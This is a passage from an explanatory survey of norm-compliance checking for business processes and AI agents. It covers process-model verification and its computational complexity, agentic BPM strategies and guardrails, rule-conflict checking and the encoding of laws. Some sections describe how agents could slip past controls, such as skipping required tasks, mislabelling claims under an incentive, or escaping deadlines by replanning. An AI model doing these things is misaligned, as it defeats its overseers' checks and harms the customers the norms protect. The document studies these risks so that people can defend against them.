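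Even with these proofs, generating a process from the rules removes one way of finding mistakes. When a lawyer writes the rules and the staff describe the process, a disagreement between the two can expose a mistake in either. If a program derives the process from the rules, a badly translated norm leads to the same mistake in both, so comparing them does not reveal it. The company therefore still needs someone to review the generated process.

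*Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) works in the opposite direction, deriving machine-readable norms from a process model. It starts from a proof that the structure of BPMN diagrams already contains obligations and permissions. These norms could help a monitor detect when an agent departs from the intended process. They could not show that the process itself breaks the law, because the complaints department's diagram would produce a policy that allows Refer before Close.

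### What a compliant result assumes

A compliant result is reliable only if the annotations are true and complete. If the analyst had forgotten to give Refer the effect "collect", all three traces of the complaints process would have passed. The annotation of Receive also assumes that the bill is not yet with a debt collector, so the check does not cover customers who complain because a collector has written to them.

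A similar question arises in the hospital model, where the case manager gathers clinical information in conversations before the patient or caregiver signs the consent form. If an analyst annotated those conversations as processing of personal data, the default ban would apply and Regorous would report a violation, unless another legal basis permitted the processing. The result could therefore depend on how the analyst interprets the word "processing" in the law.

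Annotations also tend to describe what a task achieves when it succeeds. In the model, the customer has an acknowledgement as soon as the agent performs the task Acknowledge, but in practice the email may bounce. The analyst can represent this by adding a choice between success and failure after the task. Doing so for every task would make the model much larger, so it makes sense to start with the tasks whose failure would violate a norm.

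The real process also has to follow the model. When people carry out the tasks and can change their order, Governatori treats the model only as a blueprint and recommends established methods for monitoring and auditing. An agent that chooses its own next step may also depart from the model.

Grohs, Klessascheck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can conformance checking monitor process compliance?* that organisations rarely carry out processes exactly as designed. One remedy is conformance checking, in which a program compares the log of each case with the model and lists the differences. If the annotations are accurate, a case that follows a fully compliant model complies with the norms in the rule set. A case that departs from the model may still be legal, because models usually prescribe more than the law does. For example, the telephone company could correct a bill before acknowledging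 the complaint and still meet its two-day deadline.

A model can also omit things that the law regulates. Grohs and colleagues give the example of personal data that several processes store and use. Each process may comply with the GDPR on its own, while the organisation as a whole does not. This could happen at the hospital if the admissions process recorded a patient's withdrawal of consent but the home-visit process kept using the data. A checker that examined each model separately would approve both.

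## How much computation does checking in advance take?

The complaints process has only three traces, so a program can easily list them all. The number rises steeply when tasks run in parallel. Ten tasks that staff can do in any order produce 10! = 3,628,800 traces, one for each order. An eleventh task raises the total to almost 40 million.

Decision points also multiply the number of traces. The largest model in Governatori's telecommunications evaluation has eleven two-way choices and one three-way choice, which allow up to 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 combinations. The real number is lower if some choices arise only after certain outcomes of others. Regorous took about 40 seconds to check this model, or 6.5 milliseconds per trace if there were 6,144 traces. At that speed, checking a process with ten parallel tasks would take about six and a half hours, and one with fifteen about 270 years.

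Checking one trace takes little computation. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen show in *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard* that the time needed grows at most in proportion to the product of the number of tasks, the number of obligations and the time it takes to evaluate one condition. The difficulty is the number of traces, so a better checker would have to reach a verdict without listing them, and whether it can do so depends on the norms.

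### One good trace or one bad trace

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as the square or cube. Theorists treat a problem as manageable if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and as unmanageable otherwise.

Some problems have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a program can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs.

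A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof of this kind, which a program can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if a program can also translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has such a proof, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

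To test for partial compliance, a checker searches for one compliant trace, which is enough to prove it. To test for full compliance, it searches for a violation, and a single non-compliant trace disproves full compliance. The trace in which the company refers a bill before closing the complaint is an example, and a manager could check it in a minute. A verdict of full compliance has no equally short proof in general, so the manager has to trust the checker.

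Colombo Tosatto and colleagues prove that partial compliance is NP-complete by translating into it the well-known problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. They create one task for each point, put all the tasks in parallel, and add a rule for each missing connection. Suppose the only connections run from A to B and from B to C. The rules then forbid C immediately after A, A immediately after B, and both A and B immediately after C. Of the six possible orders, only A-B-C complies, and it is also the only route. A fast test for partial compliance could therefore be used to determine quickly whether any network has such a route.

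### Which norms are hard to check?

The difficulty depends on three features of the norms:

- whether there is one obligation or many
- whether an obligation is unconditional, and so in force throughout the process, or conditional, with a trigger and a deadline
- whether its parts are literals, meaning single statements such as "ack" or "¬collect", or formulas that combine statements with "and", "or" and "not"

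The table covers structured processes, which have no loops and whose choices and parallel blocks are properly nested. It leaves out compensation.

| Number | Condition | Parts | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | unconditional | literals | polynomial | polynomial |
| many | unconditional | literals | polynomial | NP-complete |
| one | conditional | literals | polynomial | in NP |
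| many | conditional | literals | polynomial | NP-complete |
| one or many | either | formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Every entry in the last column is "in NP", which is only an upper limit and does not show that the case is hard.

For full compliance, only the third feature matters. A process fails if any trace violates any obligation, so a program can check the obligations one at a time, and checking a hundred takes about a hundred times as long as checking one.

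This shortcut does not work for partial compliance, because a single trace has to satisfy all the obligations. Suppose a process contains thirty two-way choices and must produce fifty different documents, and each branch produces some of them. Finding a trace that produces any particular document is easy, but the branch that produces one document may rule out another. Finding a trace that produces all fifty is as hard as finding values that make a logical formula true.

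### Why one obligation can be enough

A single obligation makes full compliance coNP-complete if it can contain a formula. The proof uses tautologies, which are formulas that come out true whatever the facts are, such as "the bill is correct or it is not". Deciding whether a formula is a tautology is a standard coNP-complete problem. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues show how to turn any formula into a process:

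1. For each letter in the formula, draw a choice between two tasks, one that makes the letter true and one that makes it false.
2. Put all these choices in parallel, and add a final task called Test.
3. Impose one obligation, triggered by Test, that the formula must be true.

For the formula "p or not q", this gives five tasks and four combinations of choices. A trace that makes p false and q true violates the obligation, so the process is not fully compliant. In general, the process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is a tautology, which "p or not q" is not. A formula with 30 letters needs only 61 tasks but gives more than a billion combinations.

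The translation is quick, so a fast checker for full compliance would also be a fast test for tautologies, and for every other problem in coNP. The other half of the proof is that full compliance is in coNP, because one non-compliant trace is enough to disprove full compliance.

A 2021 proof established the same result for one unconditional obligation. The trigger is unnecessary because it can be moved into the formula. The obligation then requires that, at some point in the process, Test is done and the original formula is true. The process cannot fulfil this obligation before Test, and by then every letter has its value.

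### Checking a tree instead of a list

With literals, a program can exploit the structure of the process. *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* presents a method that looks for a violation as follows:

1. Turn the process into a tree. Each task becomes a leaf, and each block becomes a node of type sequence, choice or parallel.
2. Find a leaf that triggers the obligation. If it lies on one branch of a choice, remove the other branches, which cannot occur in the same trace.
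3. Mark each of the other leaves according to whether it helps or prevents a violation.
4. Combine the marks from the leaves towards the root.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other trigger and every other obligation.

N2 fits this method if the analyst writes it as a maintenance obligation with the requirement ¬collect, the trigger "open" and the deadline ¬open. The trigger is then the task Receive, and the original complaints process gives this tree:

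```
sequence                      violation found
├─ Receive                    trigger
├─ Acknowledge                0
└─ choice                     +
   ├─ Correct and close       −
   └─ parallel                +
      ├─ Close                −
      └─ Refer                +
```

A plus means the company can carry out this part of the process so that the bill goes to a debt collector while N2 is in force. A minus means this part always ends N2 first, and a zero means neither is true.

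In the parallel block, Refer can come before Close, so the block gets a plus. The choice also gets a plus, because one bad branch is enough for a violation. In a sequence, the program reads the marks after the trigger from left to right, and the first nonzero mark determines the result. Here that mark is the plus from the choice, so the process is not fully compliant.

If the company redraws the diagram so that Refer always follows Close, the parallel block becomes a sequence. The first mark in that sequence is a minus, so the sequence gets a minus. Both branches of the choice then have a minus, and the program finds no violation.

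These marks detect only violations that occur after the complaint arrives. A second pattern covers the case where a debt collector already has the bill when the complaint arrives, but the annotation ¬collect on Receive rules that case out. Achievement obligations such as N1 need three patterns and a larger set of marks, partly because the program has to check both before and after the trigger.

The saving is largest for parallel tasks. Ten parallel tasks produce 3,628,800 traces, but their tree has 14 nodes, including the start and end. The program needs at most three marks per node, because it discards any mark that is strictly less useful than another for finding a violation. Combining two nodes therefore takes at most nine steps. The program repeats this work for each pattern, trigger and obligation, but the total remains polynomial.

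The method has no obvious extension to formulas. In the process for "p or not q", making p false leads to a violation only if another branch makes q true. A mark for one branch would have to record how that branch interacts with all the others, and the number of marks could grow as fast as the number of traces.

### How much of real compliance does the fast method cover?

Most business processes may have a suitable structure. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues cite an analysis of 604 reference models from the software company SAP, in which 406 were structured and another 78 could be converted into equivalent structured models, for a total of 80 percent. Loops, such as the one for customers who reject a proposed solution, remain a problem because a process with a loop can have infinitely many traces.

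The restrictions on norms are harder to work within. N2 applies to a disputed amount in an open complaint, unless the company suspects fraud. That condition combines three statements, so it is a formula rather than a single literal. An analyst can sometimes replace a combination with a single literal such as "protectedDispute", but only if some task always makes the whole combination true. If one task opens the complaint and a parallel task raises the suspicion of fraud, the right annotation depends on which task runs first. The method also excludes N3, because N3 deals with compensation.

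A company could still use the tree for its simpler norms and list traces for the rest. This is safe for full compliance because the company can check the obligations separately.

Other tools save time by approximating. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues describe one that runs in polynomial time by following each parallel branch separately and then merging the results. It can miss violations that depend on the order of tasks in different branches. Suppose a norm forbids payment reminders after a complaint closes, and the process closes the complaint in one branch and sends a reminder in the other. Within the second branch alone, the complaint is always open, so the tool reports no violation.

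The general problem is harder for tools based on linear temporal logic, because model checking in that logic is PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE contains both NP and coNP. Temporal logic can express more than the obligations in the table, but the compliance tools that Colombo Tosatto and colleagues discuss use it only to check the presence and order of tasks, not their effects.

### Hard in theory, often manageable in practice

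These worst-case results show that no known algorithm is fast on every possible process, but a particular company may never have a difficult one to check. The process used in the tautology proof, for example, is unlike one a company would normally use. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and colleagues say in *Efficient Full Compliance Checking of Concurrent Components for Business Process Models* that real process models are usually simple enough for a program to check every trace, except in settings with little computing power, such as blockchains.

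NP-completeness also does not prove that a problem takes exponential time. No one knows whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, which is the P versus NP question. Even a proof that they do not would not rule out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

Until recently, many researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of finding values that satisfy a formula made of clauses with three parts each. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows only as n·log log n/√(log n).

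Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. Translating a problem such as the travelling salesman's into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. In compliance checking, the new algorithm applies directly if an obligation's formula is a list of alternatives with at most three literals each, because testing whether such a formula is a tautology is 3-SAT with the answers reversed. It probably helps little with a process that has many parallel tasks, because a formula that describes their order needs many extra variables.

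The refutation is unlikely to make compliance software faster. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique today's practical SAT solvers use. Those solvers already handle many large formulas well, though without a worst-case guarantee.

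## Can an agent that chooses its own actions be verified in advance?

Checking a process model works because the diagram fixes which tasks can follow which. A complaints agent built on a language model may have no such diagram. If it has access to the mail server, the complaints system and the billing system, it can use any of them in any order.

Criado argues that nobody can prove in advance that the residents of a smart home will obey its norms, because nobody can predict what they will do. Techniques such as model checking and testing therefore do not apply. Preventing violations, for example by locking the windows whenever the air conditioner is on, would frustrate the residents and could be unsafe, because the norm's author cannot anticipate every exception. On this view, the designer has to allow violations, monitor for them and apply sanctions.

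The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion is too strong, because a model checker examines every run that the model allows and doesn't need to predict which one will happen. Nobody can predict whether Ana's bill will be correct either, but the check of the complaints process covers both cases.

Unpredictability does make the result less useful. If the model lets the complaints agent use any tool at any time, the checker will soon find a run in which the agent sends a disputed bill to a debt collector. To get a more useful result, the company has to restrict the agent and then verify the behavior that remains possible.

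### A fixed layer around a free agent

One option is to leave the agent's decisions alone and verify a layer between those decisions and the world. van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, designed such a layer for agents whose norms are unknown when they are built. Their example is a search-and-rescue robot that joins a different team on each mission. One team's norm requires it to report that it has searched a room before it goes to another. The layer breaks this norm into four simple rules:

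```
room searched   →  do not leave
room searched   →  report it, or start waiting
waiting         →  at the next step, do not leave
waiting         →  at the next step, report it, or keep waiting
```

Like the supervisor in the Pac-Man experiments, the layer blocks actions that the norms forbid, but it also triggers actions that the norms require. It works with any decision mechanism of a suitable form, so an analysis of the layer does not depend on how the robot chooses its actions.

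The four rules allow a robot to wait forever without reporting or leaving, so the team would also need a deadline. The analysis assumes that the robot's beliefs about its environment are accurate, and it doesn't cover cases in which the robot can't avoid breaking a norm.

Workflow engines, the programs that run business processes, can provide a coarser layer. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes "agentic tasks", which are steps in an ordinary process diagram that a language-model agent carries out. The diagram determines when the step happens, and the agent decides how to do it. Fournier and Limonad (2026), in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM*, go further. Their system, CUGA FLO, gives agents three levels of autonomy, which a company can switch on separately:

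- An agent carries out a task.
- An agent chooses the branch at a decision point.
- An agent changes the flow of the running process, for instance by skipping, adding or swapping tasks.

Fournier and Limonad demonstrate all three on a small loan-approval example. They describe the order of activities as fixed, but that is hard to reconcile with the third level. If the telephone company uses the corrected diagram, in which Refer always follows Close, the earlier compliance check remains valid when an agent chooses the branches, because the check covered every branch. But an agent that can skip tasks can skip Close and refer the bill while the complaint is open.

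CUGA FLO has a list of permitted and prohibited interventions for each process, which the company could use to prohibit skipping. Otherwise, the company would have to add every permitted intervention to the model and check the model again. The company should also limit the tools available within each task. If the agent that performs Acknowledge can reach the billing system, it can refer a bill during that task, and the diagram will not show the referral.

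### Checking strategies instead of a single process

A fixed diagram removes much of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the set of strategies each agent may follow. A strategy is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the agent's next action. Business process management is the discipline of designing, running and improving an organisation's processes, and the agentic version leaves some decisions to autonomous agents.

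Their example is a process for travel expenses with three agents, which can be people or programs:

| Agent | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | marks a claim as customer-facing or internal | get the claim approved |
| Expense handler | approves a customer-facing claim, denies it or asks for a new submission | approve well-documented claims, and deny or return the others |
| Manager | approves or denies an internal claim | reach a decision of either kind |

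The manager's goal is deliberately loose because the company trusts the manager's judgement. The process specification consists of 18 formulas in linear temporal logic. One requires every internal claim to go to the manager. The "environment" includes whatever the agents do not control, such as the quality of the documentation.

A strategy enforces a goal if it always succeeds, whatever the environment and the other agents do within their limits. Write *G* for the set of traces in which the agent reaches its goal, and *S* for the strategies that the other agents might use. The enforcing strategies are then:

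ENF(*G*, *S*) = all strategies *σ* for which play(*σ*, *s*, *e*) is in *G*, for every *s* in *S* and every *e*

Here *e* is a strategy of the environment that respects the process specification, and "play" is the trace that results when everyone follows their strategy. Often no strategy can guarantee success. The agent can then use a best-effort strategy, which means that no other strategy succeeds in all the same situations and in at least one more.

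The traveller's best choice depends on what the others might do. In one version of the example, the traveller assumes that the handler approves good claims and returns bad ones, and that the manager denies everything. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the traveller can then guarantee approval by always choosing the customer-facing route. This also requires assuming that the environment doesn't keep the documentation bad forever, because the claim would then go back and forth endlessly.

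In another version, each agent assumes only that the others are also doing their best. The handler can meet its goal by denying badly documented claims. The traveller therefore marks well-documented claims as customer-facing and badly documented ones as internal, where the manager might still approve them.

The process cannot verify whether a trip was internal, so the traveller may be mislabelling claims. Every resulting trace still follows the diagram, so a checker that looked only at the order of tasks would pass them all. If the company computes the strategies before it deploys the agents, it can discover the incentive to mislabel and have somebody else assign the labels.

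### Four problems and their cost

De Giacomo and colleagues define four problems that a company could give to a program:

| Problem | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Does any strategy enforce the goal? | Can the traveller be certain of approval? |
| Synthesis | Which strategy enforces it or, if none does, which is best-effort? | Which route should the traveller choose for each claim? |
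| Model checking | Does every trace that the allowed strategies can produce have a further property? | Does every claim eventually get a decision? |
| Guardrailing | Could an agent following an allowed strategy have acted as this one has so far? | Has the traveller sent a good claim to the manager? |

Model checking in this sense is the most direct answer to Criado's objection. It covers every combination of allowed strategies, so nobody needs to know which strategy an agent will choose. The telephone company could use N2 as the further property. A positive result would mean that no agent can refer a bill during an open complaint as long as all agents keep to their allowed strategies.

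All four problems are 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the process specification and the goals. The time needed to solve them can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for an input of size *n*. That is about 4.3 billion steps for *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion for *n* = 6. Some inputs provably require doubly exponential time, whereas the hardness of NP-complete problems depends on an unproved assumption.

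The property to be checked adds much less to the computation, because model checking and guardrailing are only PSPACE-complete in its size, so it is usually better to lengthen the norm than the process. Once built, the guardrail reads the history in a single pass, in time proportional to the history's length. The company would therefore do nearly all the computation before the agents start work.

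De Giacomo and colleagues point out that these are worst cases. A closely related synthesis problem for finite traces is in the same complexity class, and existing tools solve it well in practice. But they leave the implementation to future work, so the paper doesn't show how large a process the method could handle.

### Finding the agent that caused a breach

Guardrailing can also identify which agent left its allowed strategies, and when. Suppose the traveller's allowed strategies all mark good claims as customer-facing:

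1. The traveller submits a well-documented claim. All its allowed strategies are consistent with this.
2. It marks the claim as internal. No allowed strategy would do that, so the guardrail reports a breach by the traveller.
3. The manager denies the claim. The manager's goal permits either decision, so there is no second breach.

The guardrail attributes the breach to the traveller's move in step 2, because that move ruled out the last of its allowed strategies. Someone who looked only at the outcome would see a good claim denied and suspect the manager. If a central controller prescribes every agent's strategy, the controller is responsible for the breach.

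The method assumes that every agent can see the whole history. In a telephone company, one agent might handle complaints while another handles billing. If the complaints system failed to pass on Ana's complaint, the billing agent could refer her bill without knowing she had disputed it. The guardrail would attribute the violation to the billing agent, although the fault lay in the connection between the two systems.

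### Framed autonomy

Three of the paper's authors also contributed to a research manifesto, *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026). It proposes "framed autonomy", meaning that an agent should decide freely within a frame of rules and restrictions. The manifesto distinguishes an operational frame, which covers how the agent does the work, from a normative frame, which covers what it must or must not do.

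For example, a university might instruct its agent to handle a late assignment by looking up the student, recording the details in a database and sending an email. Or it could instead only prohibit the agent from deleting a rejected assignment without informing the student. The agent can then decide whether to send the email or update the database first. A set of allowed strategies is one way to define such a constraint precisely.

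The manifesto leaves open several problems that the formal paper assumes do not arise. Agents often see only part of what the others are doing. Organisations need ways to write frames, apply them to their real data and make agents use them. Liability for harm caused by an agent is also unsettled. A guardrail can identify the agent whose move caused a breach, but not who is liable. The responsibility might lie with the software developer, the organisation that set the frame or the supplier of the AI model, or the harm might arise from the interaction of several agents.

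Practitioners wanted something similar in an earlier interview study, also titled *Agentic Business Process Management* (Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, 2025). The 22 professionals interviewed asked for clear rules, audit logs and adjustable autonomy. An agent might prepare data on its own, for instance, but need closer control when it changes systems or messages outsiders. One participant would not accept an agent installing new applications by itself. Another thought an agent should get the same framework as the employee it replaces.

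A company could implement adjustable autonomy by allowing many strategies for low-risk work and very few for the rest. But only 10 of the 22 interview participants knew the term "agentic AI", and none had practical experience with it, so the interviews are better evidence of what people expected in 2025 than of what works. Participants thought organisations, developers and business leaders shared responsibility, but that the organisation deploying the agent was ultimately responsible.

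### Are the rules themselves consistent?

A company can also check a rule set before it has an agent to apply it to. Awad's tests for conflicting norms in business processes did this for rules written in temporal logic. Other researchers have built similar tools for SLEEC rules, the kind that SLEEC@run.time enforces while a robot works.

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate a whole rule set into first-order logic and look for five kinds of fault. The examples here are for the complaints agent:

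| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | applying the rule always leads to a conflict | reply to every complaint within an hour, but send nothing on the first day |
| Situational conflict | applying the rule leads to a conflict in some situations | reply within 2 days, but send nothing for 3 days if the customer reports a stolen account |
| Redundancy | other rules already imply this one | acknowledge within 3 working days, alongside N1 |
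| Insufficiency | the rules allow something they should prevent | the agent closes Ana's complaint just so that it can refer her bill |
| Over-restrictiveness | the rules prevent something the system must be able to do | the company can never collect a valid debt |

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that conflicts should be resolved before other faults, because conflicting rules make the results of the other checks unreliable. For example, if applying a rule always leads to a contradiction, the rule can appear redundant when it isn't.

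Situational conflicts are the hardest to find by reading the rules, because they can depend on time. In one example from Feng and colleagues, a care robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids opening them for the next 30 minutes. The ban covers all the remaining time, so the robot must break one of the rules. If the ban had started a minute earlier, the robot could have obeyed both.

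The researchers tested LEGOS-SLEEC on nine projects, such as care robots, a system for autonomous cars and a hospital triage system. Eight people, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a psychologist, had written 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The tool found 62 problems and took less than a minute per project. Twenty were situational conflicts, each involving only two or three rules, and more than half of the rest were insufficiencies. It found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the manual review had already removed them.

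These results are good evidence that careful people overlook faults in their own rules. They are weaker evidence of how many faults the tool misses, because the study had no independent list of faults to compare with and the method does not check for one class of situational conflict. The people who wrote the rules and judged the results were co-authors of the paper, although they had not developed the tool.

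*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a conflict that could easily arise in practice. A system is tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors when the patient's new consent settings take effect and forbid the tracking. Stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring the patient, so the controller gets stuck.

### Verifying a model of a robot

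Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, combine rule checking with verification of the agent's design. If any stage fails and the team can't fix the problem, the agent should not be deployed. Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

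```
R2  smoke alarm sounds        →  call for help in at most 2 minutes
R3  user found on the floor   →  call for help in at most 4 minutes
    exception: user has not assented  →  make no call for 4 minutes
```

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. R2 then requires a call within two minutes, while R3 forbids one for three minutes. A checker that compares the rules in pairs finds this conflict. The second tool, which examines the whole rule set, finds that R3 is also over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so R3 forbids the call when it may be needed most.

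The revised rule forbids the call only if the user is responsive and refuses, and only for one minute. The robot therefore needs a new way to check whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply. The revision also gives less weight to the user's wishes, because the robot may now call for help a minute after a clear refusal. People still have to make such choices, even when the software exposes them.

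The next stage verifies the robot itself, using a method that Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) present in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*. Engineers describe the robot's behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, and a program compares this model with the rules. In the example, the engineers have mistakenly designed the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The program finds a violation of R3:

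```
0 min   the user is on the floor; the robot is fetching ingredients
3 min   the robot abandons the ingredients
5 min   the user assents and the robot calls for help
```

The call comes a minute too late, so the engineers have to change the design. Raw counterexamples are harder to read than this one. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to help people without technical training understand and fix the conflicts. Other tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, so programmers are less likely to introduce new mistakes.

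An earlier paper, *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), considers a robot that may break a rule in exceptional circumstances, such as to save a life. The robot simulates the outcome of each possible action and selects the most ethical one. The paper develops a language for specifying this selection step, aiming to verify that the robot breaks rules only for good ethical reasons. The accuracy of the simulation is critical because a robot that wrongly predicted an accident could pass the check and still break a rule needlessly.

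All of these methods need somebody to write down the right requirements. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that behaviour people find obviously reasonable can be very difficult to express as requirements. It adds that some properties people want to verify may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle them in every case.

### Checking a plan before the agent carries it out

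An agent that commits to a plan is predictable while it follows that plan. A program can therefore check the plan just before the agent starts it, even if nobody could have predicted the plan when the agent was built.

*Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) includes the norms in the planning, using answer set programming. In its example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. The agent earns 25 points for running a hospital and 18 for organising a camp for survivors. It loses 5 points if it violates a norm by building a shelter within 3 units of time after a shock, and 10 if it fails to stop water distribution for 2 units after poison is detected. The agent prefers the plan with the highest total.

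Suppose it has these four options:

| Plan | Points for goals | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait before building, stop the water, achieve both goals | 43 | 0 | 43 |
| build too early, stop the water, achieve both goals | 43 | 5 | 38 |
| build too early, keep distributing the water, achieve both goals | 43 | 15 | 28 |
| obey both norms, run only the hospital | 25 | 0 | 25 |

If the first two plans are impossible, the agent will choose to distribute poisoned water. Shams and colleagues deliberately allow violations because an agent may have to break a minor norm to reach an important goal. But a penalty of 10 is too low here. A penalty above 43, the combined value of both goals, would rule out the third plan whenever the agent could achieve at least one goal without breaking the water norm.

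The researchers proved that their program is sound and complete, so its answers correspond exactly to the plans that their definitions allow. This guarantee covers only the planner, and the best plan can still violate a norm. Unlike a monitor, however, the planner shows violations before the agent acts. A company could reject every plan that violates N2 and accept one that risks missing an internal deadline.

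The penalty-based planner of Tummala and Inclezan is stricter in its normal mode, where no goal can justify an avoidable violation.

*Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) describes a system that checks plans for moving personal data against Japan's privacy law. The law generally forbids companies from using personal data beyond the stated purpose without consent. The system splits a plan into actions and checks each one. Three language-model agents examine the law, the business context and the risks, and a fourth combines their findings into a verdict.

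The researchers wrote 200 test cases and compared this system with a single agent. Both used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind the models of 2026:

| Type of case (50 of each) | Single agent correct | Four agents correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 16% | 90% |
| Clear violation | 100% | 100% |
| Lawful because of consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |
| All | 51% | 72% |

The single agent caught every violation, but it also rejected 84 percent of the clearly lawful actions, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The four agents avoided most of these wrongful rejections but still rejected 42 percent of the actions that were lawful because of consent. On ambiguous cases, both systems did worse than a coin toss. The four agents took 9.3 seconds per case, compared with 1.4 for the single agent, which is a small delay when the action is a large data transfer.

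A stronger model would probably score higher, but its answers would still lack the formal derivation that a theorem prover provides. Checking actions one at a time also misses violations that depend on their order. For example, a referral to a debt collector might look lawful on its own but violate N2 because a complaint arrived earlier in the plan. To catch such violations, the verifier would need the earlier steps in its context.

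### When the agent departs from its model

If an agent departs from its allowed strategies, the proof no longer covers what happens next. The guardrail detects the departure, but only after the agent has acted. That may be soon enough to correct a mislabelled expense claim, but too late to recall Ana's bill from the debt collector. The other agents can lose their guarantees too, because their strategies may rely on the first agent following its allowed strategies.

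A verified robot can follow its decision model exactly and still fail, because the proof doesn't cover the perception that its decisions depend on. If its speech recognition mistakes a refusal for consent, the robot will call for help against the user's wishes and still satisfy the formal rule.

A workflow engine can keep tasks in the right order, whichever agent performs them. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) points out that the engine can verify that a task took place and that its output has the right format, but not that the content is adequate. For example, the complaints agent could perform Acknowledge on time but send Ana a well-formatted email about somebody else's complaint.

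Approval of a plan lasts only until the agent changes the plan. When circumstances interrupt a plan, Shams and colleagues let the agent make a new one from the current state. That state has to include any obligations the old plan created, or the agent could escape a deadline by replanning. A language-model agent may also improvise after an error message without announcing a new plan, so the company needs a gate that rejects any action that isn't in the approved plan.

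The consistency check on the rules remains valid despite all of these failures because it assumes nothing about the agent. It shows only that the rules do not conflict in the ways the tool can detect, and an agent can still break them.

After an agent is updated, some checks must be repeated and others need not be. *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) notes that an agent's behaviour can change with a new model or prompt even when the process model stays the same. The telephone company would not have to recheck its rules, its diagram or the set of allowed strategies after such an update, but it would have to repeat any measurement of how often the agent departs from those strategies.

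## How accurately can laws and policies be turned into machine-readable rules?

Monitors, filters and process checkers apply the encoded rules, so a mistake in the encoding affects all of them. If an encoder accidentally wrote "3 working days" in N1, the monitor would accept late acknowledgements, the process checker would approve diagrams that allow them, and a search for conflicts between rules would not detect the error.

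Such mistakes can affect many people before anyone corrects them. Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically matched data to find welfare overpayments, contained legal errors. The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, which led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### What an encoder decides

Most encoding problems are harder to spot than a wrong number. N2 forbids any "debt-collection step" on a disputed amount, so the encoder has to decide which of the company's actions count. The encoder also has to decide how finely to split a clause. For example, Australia's Copyright Act allows fair dealing for "research or study", which could become one condition or two. The scope of an exception can also be unclear. The fraud exception to N2 might lift the ban for only the suspicious bill or for every bill the customer has disputed.

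Here are two ways to encode N2:

```
both:     openComplaint, disputedAmount  ⇒O  ¬collect

wide:     referral → collect        reminder → collect
narrow:   referral → collect
```

They give different verdicts on the same trace:

| Day | Event | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana disputes a bill by email | pending | pending |
| Tuesday | the agent sends her a reminder that the bill is overdue | violated | pending |
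| Thursday | the agent closes the resolved complaint | violated | fulfilled |

Both readings are defensible. The reminder is for money Ana says she doesn't owe, but it is also a routine message that most people would not call debt collection. Neither encoding contains a logical error, so a program cannot determine which one to use.

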